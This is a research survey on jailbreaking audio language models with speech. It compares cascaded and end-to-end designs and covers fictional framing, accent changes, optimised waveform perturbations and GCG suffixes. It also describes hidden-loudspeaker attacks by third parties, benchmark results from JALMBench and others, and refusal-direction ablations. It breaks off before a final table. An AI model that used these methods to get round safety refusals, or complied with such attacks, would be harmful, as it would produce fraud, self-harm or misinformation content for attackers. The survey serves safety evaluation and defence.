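# Spoken jailbreaks of audio language models: AdvWave, PAIR-style attacks and how they differ from text attacks

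## What is a spoken jailbreak, and what does the model receive?

An audio language model (ALM, LAM or LALM) accepts audio, usually speech, as input and answers in text, speech or both. Developers train these models, like text chatbots, to refuse requests for harmful material, such as instructions for a fraud. A jailbreak is an input designed to make the model answer such a request anyway, and in a spoken jailbreak that input reaches the model as sound. The sound may be an ordinary synthetic voice reading a carefully worded story, the plain request spoken in a particular accent, or the request followed by a second of noise that a computer has tuned to make the model comply.

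Which of these can work depends a good deal on what the language model receives. In some products it receives only a transcript, so tone of voice can influence it only by causing a transcription error. In others it receives numbers computed from the sound itself.

### From waveform to answer

A spoken request starts as a waveform, a long list of air-pressure measurements produced by a microphone or a text-to-speech program. At 16,000 measurements a second, a common rate for speech models, a four-second request is a list of 64,000 numbers. Every audio language model has to shrink that list into something its language model can process.

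A cascaded model does so with a speech recogniser, which writes a transcript and passes it to an ordinary language model. *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's voice mode for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worked this way, with one model transcribing the audio, a second answering in text and a third reading the answer aloud. Transcription reduces the 64,000 numbers to perhaps a dozen words, which carry no trace of the speaker's anger or accent unless it made the recogniser write a wrong word. Attacking a cascaded model is therefore much like attacking a text chatbot, except that the recogniser may mishear some of the attacker's words.

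An end-to-end model has no such transcript between the sound and the language model. According to *AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025), developers moved to this design because cascades are slow, lose everything that is not text, and carry errors from one stage into the next. End-to-end models differ in whether the audio encoder, which condenses the waveform, outputs real-valued vectors or items from a fixed list.

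Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio has a continuous encoder, the kind that puts out vectors. Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, describe the steps. The system resamples the audio to 16,000 measurements a second and computes a mel-spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands. It takes a new reading every 10 milliseconds, so the four-second request yields about 400 columns. An encoder that the developers initialised from Whisper-large-v3, OpenAI's speech recogniser, turns the columns into vectors. After two halvings, one inside Whisper and one in a pooling layer, each vector covers about 40 milliseconds. Roughly 100 vectors then enter Qwen-7B, a text language model, which writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training maximises the probability

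$$P_\theta\left(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \mathrm{Encoder}_\phi(a)\right)$$

where $a$ is the audio, $x_t$ the next text token, $x_{<t}$ the text tokens before it, and $\theta$ and $\phi$ the weights of the language model and the encoder. No transcript appears in the expression. A small change anywhere in the waveform can shift the vectors a little, and with them the probability of every word in the answer, including the first word of a refusal.

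Qwen2-Audio is an old model, but researchers still test it. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a hallucination benchmark, includes it alongside newer systems such as Covo-Audio, which also takes in continuous audio through a Whisper encoder. Qwen3-Omni, the successor to Qwen2-Audio, replaces the Whisper-based encoder with one that Alibaba trained from scratch on about 20 million hours of audio. The new encoder works at 12.5 steps a second, according to *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (2025), so the same request would occupy about 50 positions instead of 100.

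SpeechGPT, from Fudan University, has a discrete encoder, which maps each short stretch of audio to one token from a fixed list. In the design of Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SpeechGPT*, a speech model named HuBERT first computes a vector for each stretch. A clustering step then replaces the vector with the number of the nearest of $K$ cluster centres and merges neighbouring repeats, so that a run such as 57, 57, 57, 12, 12 becomes 57, 12. The developers added these $K$ numbers to the vocabulary of the text model LLaMA-13B:

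$$V'' = V \cup V'$$

Here $V$ is the set of text tokens and $V'$ is the set of new audio tokens. The language model receives a spoken request as a sequence of audio tokens, each one of $K$ possible tokens. Because of the rounding, an attacker's change to the waveform has no effect unless it moves some stretch of sound into a different cluster.

SpeechGPT's developers trained it to write a transcript of the spoken request, then a text answer, and then audio tokens that a separate component turns into a voice. The language model writes the transcript itself after receiving the request as audio tokens, using the same weights that produce the answer. Discrete encoders also differ in what they discard. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes phonetic tokens from codec tokens, which come from audio compression and retain more acoustic detail.

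End-to-end models can still use something like text internally. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compares four speech models with five cascades on six tasks and finds that some architectures behave much more like cascades than others. Erasing text-like representations from inside the end-to-end models hurt their performance, which is evidence that the models depend on them. The term "end-to-end" describes what goes into the language model, so how far a given model treats speech as if it were text has to be measured, and the result may be different for refusals than for ordinary tasks.

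### What the attacker changes

An attacker can change the words of a request, the manner of speaking or the waveform.

Attacks on the words include fictional framing, persuasion and automated rewriting. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a text attack that researchers have adapted to speech, one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to jailbreak another. Text-to-speech software then reads the prompt aloud in an ordinary voice. A text-transferred attack is a jailbreak written for text models and simply converted to audio.

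Attacks on the manner of speaking keep the request the same but vary the accent, emotion, age or gender of the voice. Attacks on the waveform modify a recording. Some apply standard processing such as echo, compression or background noise. Others compute a perturbation that makes a particular model more likely to comply. The perturbation can be a pattern of small changes to the recording or an extra stretch of sound added to it.

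*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same division, calling the layers semantic, acoustic and signal. It adds an embedding layer for attacks that work on a model's internal representations, for instance by searching for a harmful sequence of audio tokens and then synthesising a sound that produces it. That example can be grouped with the waveform attacks here, because the attacker still delivers an engineered waveform.

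The layers overlap. Feng and colleagues put speaking rate in the acoustic layer when the synthetic voice talks faster, and tempo in the signal layer when software speeds up the recording, though the model receives faster speech in both cases. They also put translation into another language in the acoustic layer, even though it changes every word and keeps only the intent.

The name AdvWave covers both a white-box attack that optimises a sound and a black-box attack in which a language model rewrites the request after each failure and text-to-speech reads it aloud. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark of attacks, lists AdvWave as "audio-originated", but its main results use the black-box version, which changes the words.

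New words reach the language model in all three designs. In a cascaded design, a new accent or added noise reaches it only through the transcript, so attacks that rely on them should probably do little beyond causing misspellings.

### Access, and whose conversation it is

An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and weights, and can use them to compute gradients. These show whether to raise or lower each of the 64,000 numbers in the request to make a chosen answer more probable. Anyone can do this with Qwen2-Audio, because Alibaba released the weights. An attacker with black-box access, such as an ordinary GPT-4o customer, can only submit audio and observe the response. Some attackers fall between the two, with access to the encoder but not the language model. A customer can also tune a sound on an open model and try it on the closed one.

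Access is a separate matter from the attacker's place in the conversation. In most of the research the attacker is the user, who wants the harmful answer and controls the entire input. Chen and colleagues call this the strong adversary. Their weak adversary is a third party who adds sound to somebody else's conversation, for example from a hidden loudspeaker near a smart speaker or an information kiosk. If $x^0$ is a recording that the attacker has chosen and $\delta$ the perturbation, the user who attacks directly submits

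$$x^0 + \delta$$

while in the third party's case the model receives

$$x^u \,\|\, (x^0 + \delta)$$

where $x^u$ is whatever the victim happened to say and $\|$ means that one sound follows the other.

The second problem is harder. The third party does not know $x^u$ or its length in advance, so one sound has to work after many different requests. The sound also has to work when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone, without people in the room noticing what it is for. Chen and colleagues propose a device that detects the end of the victim's speech, which takes about 25 milliseconds on average, and then plays a sound as short as half a second. Including the model's usual latency, they estimate a total delay of 0.9 to 1.9 seconds, just under the two seconds they assume users will tolerate. The purpose also differs, since the victim asked for something harmless and the attacker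 wants the model to reply with insults, misinformation or encouragement to self-harm.

Ordinary users, as well as third parties, may play sound over the air. Shen and colleagues attacked GPT-4o as ordinary users, playing synthetic speech from a laptop about 10 centimetres from a phone because OpenAI then offered its voice mode only in the ChatGPT app. Where a developer offers a programming interface, the same user could upload an audio file instead.

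### From wrong transcripts to harmful answers

Research on hostile audio is older than audio language models, and it began with the third party. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, distorted commands such as "OK Google" until most people could not make them out, and played them to phones about three metres away. The phones recognised the distorted version of that phrase in 95% of trials, while human listeners transcribed it correctly 22% of the time. (The method was erratic: 94% of listeners understood the distorted "call 911".) Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, then showed that an attacker with white-box access to the recogniser DeepSpeech could take any recording and make it transcribe as any chosen phrase. They searched for the quietest perturbation $\delta$ that satisfies

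$$C(x+\delta) = t$$

where $C$ is the recogniser's transcript and $t$ the target phrase. They succeeded for every pair of recording and phrase that they tried, with perturbations on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, though they fed the files directly to the recogniser and did not play them through a loudspeaker.

A jailbreak asks for something else. Suppose an attacker makes the recogniser in a cascaded model write down a harmful request. The attacker has then achieved no more than typing it would have, and the language model can still refuse. Against an end-to-end model there is no transcript to falsify in the first place. The usual white-box method is to search for a perturbation that minimises

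$$\mathcal{L}\left(M(x^0+\delta),\, y\right)$$

where $M$ is the model and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that is large when the model gives the target text $y$ a low probability. In Carlini and Wagner's problem the target $t$ is the entire output. In this one $y$ is only an agreeable opening, and the attacker relies on the model to continue from there with a harmful answer that nobody wrote in advance. It may instead agree and then give useless advice, or change course after a sentence.

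That difference carries over to the scoring. Carlini and Wagner could count a success whenever the transcript matched the target letter for letter. With a jailbreak somebody or something has to read the answer and decide whether it is harmful. This is the judge, which can be a person, a simple rule, a classifier or another language model. The attack success rate is then the share of harmful requests for which the judge says yes:

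$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E\left(\tilde{x}_i, M(\tilde{x}_i)\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of harmful requests, $\tilde{x}_i$ is request $i$ after the attack has transformed it, $M(\tilde{x}_i)$ is the model's response, and $E$ is 1 if the judge labels the response harmful and 0 otherwise.

In the formula, $E$ and the query budget vary from paper to paper. Researchers dispute which judges to trust for $E$. Peng and colleagues have GPT-4o rate each response from 1 to 5 and count a 4 or a 5 as a success. The query budget is the number of attempts an attack may make on one request. For one of their attacks, Peng and colleagues try 40 rewordings of each request and count a success if any works.

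The first jailbreaks of audio language models appeared in May 2024, in two papers that took very different approaches. VoiceJailbreak, by Shen and colleagues, changes the words by placing the request in a short piece of fiction with a setting, a character and a plot. They tried three such stories on 30 forbidden questions, and two of the authors judged the responses by hand. The success rate was 0.778 (70 of 90 trials). The paper's abstract compares this with 0.033, the rate for text jailbreaks read aloud. But the plain questions, spoken with no jailbreak, succeeded at a rate of 0.233, which is the fairer baseline for judging what the fiction added.

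In *SpeechGuard* (2024), Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues at Amazon attacked models by changing the waveform. They recorded 15 people reading 180 harmful questions, used white-box access to compute barely perceptible perturbations, and used the language model Claude 2.1 to judge the results. The average success rate was 90%, against 10% for attacks that reused a perturbation computed for a different model or recording. The 90% was measured on research models that the team had built from a speech encoder and small open language models and had safety-trained themselves, so it is weak evidence of how a commercial system of the time would have fared.

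## Are models more likely to answer a harmful request when it is spoken?

On average, models are slightly more likely to answer a harmful request when it is spoken, but the effect varies widely between models. Peng and colleagues gave 12 audio language models the same 246 harmful requests as text and as speech, with no jailbreak added. The attack success rate was 17.0% for text and 21.5% for speech, and two of the models account for the whole difference.

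### The same requests, typed and spoken

Peng and colleagues drew the requests in JALMBench from four existing safety benchmarks. They removed near-duplicates and anything harmless, such as a question about commodity trading strategies. The remaining 246 requests average 12 words and divide almost evenly among seven topics, including misinformation, hate and physical harm. Google's text-to-speech software read each one aloud in a neutral American voice. The rest of the benchmark, more than 1,000 hours of audio, consists of variations on these requests: 4,182 recordings in other voices, accents and languages, 11,070 text jailbreaks with spoken versions, and 229,857 recordings produced by attacks designed for audio.

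The table gives each model's success rate on the plain requests. The last column gives each model's accuracy on a spoken multiple-choice quiz, which Peng and colleagues ran separately.

| Model | Audio encoder | Text (%) | Speech (%) | Spoken quiz (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | discrete | 29.8 | 20.7 | 3.3 |
| Spirit LM | discrete | 56.1 | 27.2 | 9.7 |
| GLM-4-Voice | discrete | 18.7 | 19.5 | 52.5 |
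| SALMONN | continuous | 38.2 | 38.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | continuous | 6.9 | 7.3 | 44.2 |
| LLaMA-Omni | continuous | 9.6 | 58.9 | 27.3 |
| DiVA | continuous | 5.3 | 7.7 | 36.0 |
| Freeze-Omni | continuous | 9.8 | 13.0 | 30.8 |
| VITA-1.0 | continuous | 12.6 | 41.5 | 29.9 |
| VITA-1.5 | continuous | 12.6 | 14.6 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | undisclosed | 0.8 | 3.3 | 88.6 |
| Gemini-2.0 | undisclosed | 4.1 | 5.7 | 87.0 |

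Peng and colleagues report two speech figures for GLM-4-Voice. Their detailed results on plain requests give 19.5%, which is the figure behind the headline average of 21.5%. Their tables on voices and languages give 26.4% for what should be the same recordings, which would raise the average to 22.1%. They also use 26.4% as the baseline when they calculate how much the audio attacks add.

LLaMA-Omni, a research model that connects Whisper to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered about six times as many harmful requests in speech as in text, and VITA-1.0 answered more than three times as many. Without these two, the overall difference reverses, and the other ten models answered an average of 18.2% in text and 15.8% in speech. This is because two of the ten, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, gave fewer harmful answers to speech. The remaining eight answered more harmful requests in speech, by between 0.4 and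 3.2 percentage points. The difference is a single request for Qwen2-Audio (18 instead of 17) and six for GPT-4o-Audio. The consistency across these eight models is some evidence for a small general effect, though one much smaller than the effect on LLaMA-Omni.

But Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, found that Qwen2-Audio gave harmful responses more often when questions were spoken. They tested it on 350 harmful questions, also read aloud by Google's software, and sampled five responses to each. The share of harmful responses was 10.93% for typed questions and 28.11% for spoken ones. In both conditions they added a typed instruction asking for detailed steps. That instruction had raised the rate for typed questions from 6.59% to 10.93%, and it may have a larger effect when the harmful part of the request is spoken and the typed part looks innocent. The two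 studies also used different questions and judges, and Yang and colleagues sampled randomly while Peng and colleagues always took the most probable token, so comparing their results can't show why they differ.

*Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* reports a higher number in its abstract, an average attack success rate of 69.14% on spoken questions across four open models. This rate counts a question as a success if any of the five responses to it was harmful. When each response is counted separately, the average is 51.4%. Gemini-1.5-Pro, the only commercial model tested, gave harmful responses to 0.44% of spoken attempts.

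### A model that mishears can look safe

A model has to understand a harmful request before it can give a useful harmful answer. If misheard requests never lead to harmful answers, then

$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{understood}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{understood})$$

A model that interprets half of the spoken requests correctly and gives harmful answers to 40% of those would score 20%. A model that interprets every request correctly and gives harmful answers to 20% would get the same score. However, the first model's score would double to 40% if its developers improved its speech comprehension enough for it to interpret every request correctly.

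Peng and colleagues suggest that SpeechGPT and Spirit LM gave fewer harmful answers to speech because they understood it poorly. The quiz scores support this explanation. Guessing among four options would earn about 25%, but these models scored 3.3% and 9.7%, so they mostly failed to produce an identifiable answer. By the formula above, if SpeechGPT understood about 70% of the spoken requests, that alone would explain its drop from 29.8% to 20.7%, without any extra caution about speech. For Spirit LM, the figure is about 48%.

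The quiz is a rough measure, though. Its questions last 19 seconds on average, far longer than a 12-word request, and it also tests whether a model can follow the instruction to name an option. SALMONN scored 2.6% but gave harmful answers to 38.6% of the spoken requests, so it must have understood at least that many.

Yang and colleagues also distinguished refusal from confusion by looking at how responses begin. Qwen2-Audio's safe responses usually opened with an explicit refusal. The smaller version of SALMONN, with 7 billion parameters (SALMONN-7B), opened its safe and harmful responses in much the same way. It attempted to answer everything but often went off topic, and the judge counted irrelevant answers as safe. These answers, rather than any safety improvement, explain why only 24.00% of SALMONN-7B's responses to typed questions were judged harmful, against 39.96% for Vicuna-7B, the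 text model it is built on.

A more direct remedy is to leave misunderstood requests out of the calculation. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, which tested Qwen2-Audio and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal with 1,400 spoken requests. Among requests that the models understood, the success rate was 11.44% for Qwen2-Audio and 9.91% for Phi-4. Only about half of the responses were refusals (46.21% and 49.97%). Most of the rest were harmless answers, which a search for the words "I'm sorry" would misclassify. Aloufi and colleagues also found that safety was worse on speech than on text, by about 31% in relative terms for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4. This is further evidence that Qwen2-Audio really is less safe on speech, despite its near-tie in JALMBench. One weakness of the method is that it infers comprehension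 from the request and the response together, and a bare refusal gives little indication of what the model heard.

### Noise beside a typed question

If speech weakens refusal, the cause could be hearing the harmful words or the presence of any audio. Yang and colleagues tested the second possibility by typing the harmful question and attaching a recording without speech. Each recording lasted between 2 and 14 seconds and was either silence, random noise with the same mean and variance as their speech recordings, or random noise from a standard normal distribution.

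For Qwen-Audio, the predecessor of Qwen2-Audio, the success rate changed by up to 32.58%. These are almost certainly percentage points, because the rate with no audio was 19.71% and the chart goes up to about 50%. This was the largest change among many combinations of sound and length, and a question again counted as a success if any of five responses was harmful. Random noise affected all four open models in the experiment, while silence had a marked effect only on Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio.

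So a meaningless sound can change whether a model refuses a question it received as text. Neither the model's comprehension of speech nor anything about the speaker can explain this.

The result also makes the text rates in JALMBench harder to interpret. Six of the 12 models require audio input, so Peng and colleagues attached one second of silence to each typed request for those models. The six include LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0, the two models with the largest gaps. The silence is unlikely to explain a gap of 49 points, because one second is shorter than anything Yang and colleagues tried, and SALMONN, which appears in both experiments, hardly reacted to silence. However, the effect of silence on LLaMA-Omni is unknown.

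### Does safety training on text carry over to speech?

Most audio language models begin as text models trained to refuse harmful requests, to which developers attach an audio encoder before continuing the training. Peng and colleagues propose that refusal carries over to speech only if the language model represents spoken and typed requests alike. If a spoken request for malware produces nearly the same internal vectors as a typed one, the model should refuse it too, but if the vectors fall in a region that safety training never covered, the model may comply.

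They looked for this in LLaMA-Omni, Qwen2-Audio and GLM-4-Voice. GPT-4o wrote a harmless counterpart to each harmful request (a tutorial on bombs became one on papier-mâché volcanoes), and they added versions of the harmful requests that use a persuasion jailbreak. They gave the models every request as both text and speech, and took the hidden states (the vectors inside the language model) from the last layer. They then plotted these in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together.

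In LLaMA-Omni, typed requests formed separate groups, but harmful and harmless spoken requests fell into one cluster. Qwen2-Audio kept the kinds of spoken request apart, and in GLM-4-Voice the spoken and typed requests overlapped. This fits the success rates, since only LLaMA-Omni had a large gap between speech and text. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their plot of Qwen-Audio, where typed questions separated into harmful and harmless but spoken ones mixed. With the typed instruction included, Qwen-Audio's share of harmful responses rose from 19.49% in text to 56.65% in speech.

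The match is suggestive, but a t-SNE plot is weak evidence. t-SNE reduces thousands of dimensions to two, and the distances between clusters in the plot need not correspond to distances in the model. A person then judges by eye whether the groups overlap. Even an accurate plot would not show whether the separation affects the model's response.

A small gap also doesn't show how safe a model is. SALMONN's text and speech rates in JALMBench are almost identical, at around 38%, but its language model is Vicuna, which Yang and colleagues point out has no safety alignment to pass on.

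### Are discrete encoders safer?

Peng and colleagues argue from these plots that turning audio into discrete tokens, and training on interleaved audio and text, lets safety generalise from one to the other, while continuous encoders have a harmful mismatch unless developers correct for it. They call the token-based design the most promising path to robust models.

Their own results do little to support this. Four of the seven open models with continuous encoders (Qwen2-Audio, DiVA, Freeze-Omni and VITA-1.5) had lower success rates in speech than any of the three discrete models. Five of the seven had gaps of 3.2 points or less. GLM-4-Voice's gap of 0.8 points is also small, but if the correct speech figure is 26.4%, the gap is 7.7 points, larger than any of those five.

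GLM-4-Voice is also the only discrete model that JALMBench plots. An appendix adds three more models, all with continuous encoders. The other discrete models, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, have much lower rates for speech than for text, most likely because they understand speech badly. The argument therefore depends on GLM-4-Voice alone, which differs from LLaMA-Omni in its language model and training as well as its encoder. A fair test would compare two models that differ only in their encoder, and JALMBench contains no such pair.

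### Intervening on the refusal itself

A stronger test of the shared-representation account is to change the hidden states and see whether refusal changes. Foo and Lee (2026) did this with five models in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, using 588 harmful spoken requests and 588 harmless ones on the same subjects.

They first averaged the hidden states at a given layer for each group and took the normalised difference:

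$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}_H - \boldsymbol{\mu}_B}{\lVert \boldsymbol{\mu}_H - \boldsymbol{\mu}_B \rVert}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}_H$ is the mean for harmful requests and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_B$ the mean for harmless ones. They then removed this direction from each hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ while the model processed new requests,

$$\mathbf{h}_{\perp} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{r})\,\mathbf{r}$$

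and rescaled the result to its original length. To measure the effect they compared the scores $z_t$ that the model gives to possible first tokens of its answer:

$$G = \log\sum_{t\in R} e^{z_t} - \log\sum_{t\in C} e^{z_t}$$

$R$ contains typical openings of a refusal, such as "Sorry", and $C$ contains typical openings of a compliant answer, such as "Sure". A higher $G$ means the model leans more strongly towards refusing.

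Removing the direction at layer 16 of the 28 language-model layers in Qwen2.5-Omni lowered the average $G$ from 6.85 to −0.25. Removing the corresponding direction where audio enters the language model changed it by only 0.013. The audio still mattered, since blanking the encoder's entire output lowered $G$ by 4.7. Foo and Lee then computed the direction from typed requests alone. Removing it while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the direction computed from speech. In this model, the refusal of spoken requests appears to depend on much the same internal feature as the refusal of typed ones, as the shared-representation account predicts.

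Their experiment also shows why plots of hidden states can mislead. At layer 8, the direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but removing it at that layer alone changed $G$ by only 0.10. Similarly, a clean gap between two clusters in a plot shows that the information is present, but not how much it affects $G$.

Foo and Lee generated the harmless requests from templates, so the direction partly captures phrasing and the layer-16 effect is somewhat overstated. When they recomputed the direction with naturally worded harmless requests, the effect shrank from 7.10 to 1.79, still far larger than at layer 8. Effects on the first token also don't reliably predict the full answer. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers but none of DeSTA2.5's, although $G$ fell by a similar amount in both. All the speech was synthetic and read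 word for word, so a model might be transcribing it internally and refusing the transcript.

The choice of models is the more serious limitation for understanding the text-speech gap. Foo and Lee had to exclude LLaMA-Omni because it refused almost none of the spoken requests, which left no refusal to remove. Their study therefore gives good evidence about how refusal carries over to speech in some models, but not about why it fails to in LLaMA-Omni, where the failure is most striking. The inherited language model cannot fully explain the difference, because Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni both inherit Qwen2.5-7B, yet Audio Flamingo 3 refused 68% of harmful spoken requests and Qwen2.5-Omni refused all of them.

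*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) examines how further training on harmless material erodes a model's refusal. In Qwen2.5-Omni, where spoken and typed inputs occupy overlapping regions, training on either one weakened the refusal signal in the later layers. In the other model it analyses, training on audio eroded refusal but training on text did not. The paper attributes this to audio falling in a region that the original safety training covered poorly. If that is right, adding speech to a text model could weaken its refusal of spoken requests but not of typed ones. LLaMA-Omni's results fit that pattern, though nobody has yet shown that adding speech caused them in this way.

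## Why do many text jailbreaks fail when they are read aloud?

Many text jailbreaks fail in speech because they depend on exact symbols that a voice cannot convey or take longer to read aloud than the model's audio input allows. A plain request of a dozen words has neither problem. Some jailbreaks in ordinary language work about as well spoken as typed, but studies disagree about how common these are.

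### Five text attacks in a synthetic voice

Chen and colleagues applied five text attacks to 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of 520. DeepInception wraps the request in nested stories. DAN ("Do Anything Now") assigns the model a persona without rules. The In-Context Attack (ICA) puts examples of harmful questions and answers before the request. A multilingual attack translates the request. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) adds a string of optimised gibberish to the end.

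Chen and colleagues converted the prompts to speech with XTTS-V2, an open text-to-speech model, and submitted each one ten times. They counted a success if a classifier judged any of the ten responses to be a jailbreak. The five attacks had an average success rate of 9.1% on three end-to-end models, compared with 42.7% on text models.

SpeechGPT, the discrete model in the test, gave harmful answers to 16% of plain requests read aloud. The four attacks written in ordinary language lowered that to between 0% and 4%, while GCG raised it to 35%. But on FunAudioLLM, a cascaded model, the same four attacks succeeded on 82% to 98% of requests when spoken, compared with 68% to 100% when typed. GCG's success rate on that model fell from 49% when typed to 15% when spoken, below the 24% for plain requests read aloud.

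FunAudioLLM transcribed the long prompts well enough to comply with them, so the synthetic voice must have been intelligible. The prompts must therefore have failed on SpeechGPT because of how it takes in audio.

### Symbols that speech cannot carry

GCG searches for a suffix $s$ of $m$ text tokens that makes an agreeable opening $y$ as probable as possible:

$$s^* = \arg\min_{s \in V^m} \mathcal{L}\left(M(q \,\|\, s),\, y\right)$$

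$q$ is the harmful request, $V$ is again the set of text tokens, and $\mathcal{L}$ is again the loss. In each round, GCG uses gradients to list the most promising replacements for every token in the suffix. It tries a random selection of these, keeps the best one and repeats. The search doesn't favour words a person could say, so the result is usually a jumble of word fragments and punctuation.

Text-to-speech software damages this string. It cannot pronounce punctuation, which made up an average of 7% of the symbols in Chen and colleagues' suffixes. It can pronounce an invented word, but a speech recogniser will probably transcribe the sound as a different word. When Chen and colleagues transcribed the spoken suffixes with Whisper-large-v3, the word error rate was 49%, meaning that the number of wrong, missing and extra words was about half the number of words in the original. Song, Jiang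 and colleagues (2025) reported in *Audio Jailbreak*, a separate paper from Chen and colleagues' despite the title, that Google's text-to-speech software spelled out garbled words letter by letter instead of reading them.

In a cascaded model, the language model receives a transcript that differs from the optimised suffix in about half its words. Such changes weaken the suffix, because GCG optimised its tokens to work together. That would explain why the attack success rate on FunAudioLLM fell from 49% to 15%, though Chen and colleagues measured the success rate and the damage to the suffixes separately. Typing the damaged suffixes into the text model would test this more directly.

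Chen and colleagues say GCG does better against end-to-end models because these models avoid the transcription errors. But they receive vectors or audio tokens instead of the text tokens GCG chose, and GCG computed no gradients for those inputs, so it is odd that the suffix helps at all. Perhaps any strange sound after the request weakens refusal, as Yang and colleagues found when they attached random noise to typed questions. Comparing the GCG suffix with a random one of the same length, also read aloud, would show how much the optimisation contributes.

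### Prompts that overrun the audio limit

The other four attacks consist of words that text-to-speech software can read, but their prompts are long. Whisper's encoder, which many continuous models use, accepts 30 seconds of audio. SpeechGPT's tokeniser has a limit of 512 tokens. Chen and colleagues measured the average length of each attack:

| Attack | Duration when spoken (seconds) | Audio tokens | Text tokens for the same words |
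|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 41 | 1,175 | 118 |
| DAN | 56 | 1,688 | 194 |
| ICA | 57 | 1,567 | 193 |
| Multilingual | 136 | 4,082 | 497 |

All four exceed both limits when spoken but would fit within 512 tokens as text. The same words take eight to ten times as many tokens in audio. These figures imply roughly 29 audio tokens a second, so SpeechGPT reaches its limit after about 18 seconds.

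Where the attacker puts the request affects which part of the prompt the model misses. In ICA, the request comes after the examples. When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2-Audio a spoken ICA prompt with one example, the model answered the question in the example and ignored the actual request. Submitting the same recording ten times does little to help, since the model misses the request every time.

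Peng and colleagues tested ICA in JALMBench with one, two and three examples. The three-example recordings last 330.4 seconds on average. The request takes only a few seconds at the end, so an encoder that keeps the first 30 seconds would process 9% of the recording and none of the request. At SpeechGPT's rate, the whole recording would need about 9,500 tokens, more than 18 times the limit.

The average success rate over 12 models fell from 30.9% with one example to 18.9% with two and 10.6% with three. VITA-1.0's rate fell from 62.6% to 12.6% and then to zero, while GLM-4-Voice's stayed between 26.0% and 29.7%, so the effect of length varies widely between models.

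LLaMA-Omni's results are harder to explain. Its rate fell from 92.3% with one example to 0.0% with two and 2.8% with three. If the three examples are of similar length, one alone lasts well over a minute, which should already exceed the 30-second limit of the model's Whisper encoder. But LLaMA-Omni could hardly have answered the request 92.3% of the time without receiving it.

The scoring may be part of the explanation. In JALMBench, Peng and colleagues' judge gives a response with prohibited content a 4, which counts as a success, even if the response does not directly fulfil the user's intent. A model that answered the harmful question in the example could therefore count as a success there, whereas Chen and colleagues treat the same behaviour as a failure. Reading LLaMA-Omni's responses would show whether this happened.

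### Readable attacks on three models

If pronunciation were the main obstacle, more readable attacks should do better in speech. Kang, Xu and Li (2025) provide a rough test of this in *AdvWave*. As baselines for their white-box attack, also called AdvWave, they used OpenAI's text-to-speech software to read out three existing text attacks on all 520 AdvBench requests. GCG adds a suffix with no constraint on readability. BEAST also adds a suffix, but its search favours fluent text. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to evolve readable prompts, which add a lot of text to the original request.

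The table gives success rates according to a language-model judge, which checks that a response is harmful and matches the request.

| Model | Plain request, spoken (%) | GCG (%) | BEAST (%) | AutoDAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 5.3 | 17.0 | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.5 | 6.9 | 10.4 | 72.3 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 52.3 | 54.6 | 52.3 | 24.2 |

Only Qwen2-Audio follows the expected order. On SpeechGPT and LLaMA-Omni, AutoDAN did worse than the plain request, which fits the length limits because its prompt is long. But Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni both use a Whisper encoder, so a 30-second limit alone cannot explain why AutoDAN succeeded three times as often on one as on the other.

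Kang and colleagues also scored the responses with a simpler rule that counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. By that rule, AutoDAN succeeded 95.7% of the time on LLaMA-Omni. The model almost never refused, but only about a quarter of its responses were harmful and on topic, as one might expect if it had received part of a long story.

SpeechGPT behaved differently. All but 0.4% of its responses to AutoDAN contained a refusal phrase, which points to actual refusals and not confusion. (SpeechGPT often repeats a request before answering it, so a refusal phrase quoted in the jailbreak could also trigger the rule.)

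Another weakness of these baselines is that Kang and colleagues optimised the text attacks on different language models from the ones inside the audio systems. They used Llama 2 for SpeechGPT (which contains LLaMA-13B) and LLaMA-Omni (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), and Qwen2 for Qwen2-Audio (Qwen-7B). An attack could therefore fail because speech damaged it, or because it never worked on that language model. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem for GCG by running it on the language model inside each system.

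### Text jailbreaks that work in speech

JALMBench contains the largest comparison of the same jailbreaks in text and speech, and Peng and colleagues conclude from it that audio generally gives higher success rates. They used DeepInception, DAN, ICA and PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts). For PAP, GPT-4 wrote 40 versions of each request using persuasion techniques from social science.

The table shows the average success rate for typed prompts, then for spoken ones. The last two columns separate the ten open models from GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini-2.0.

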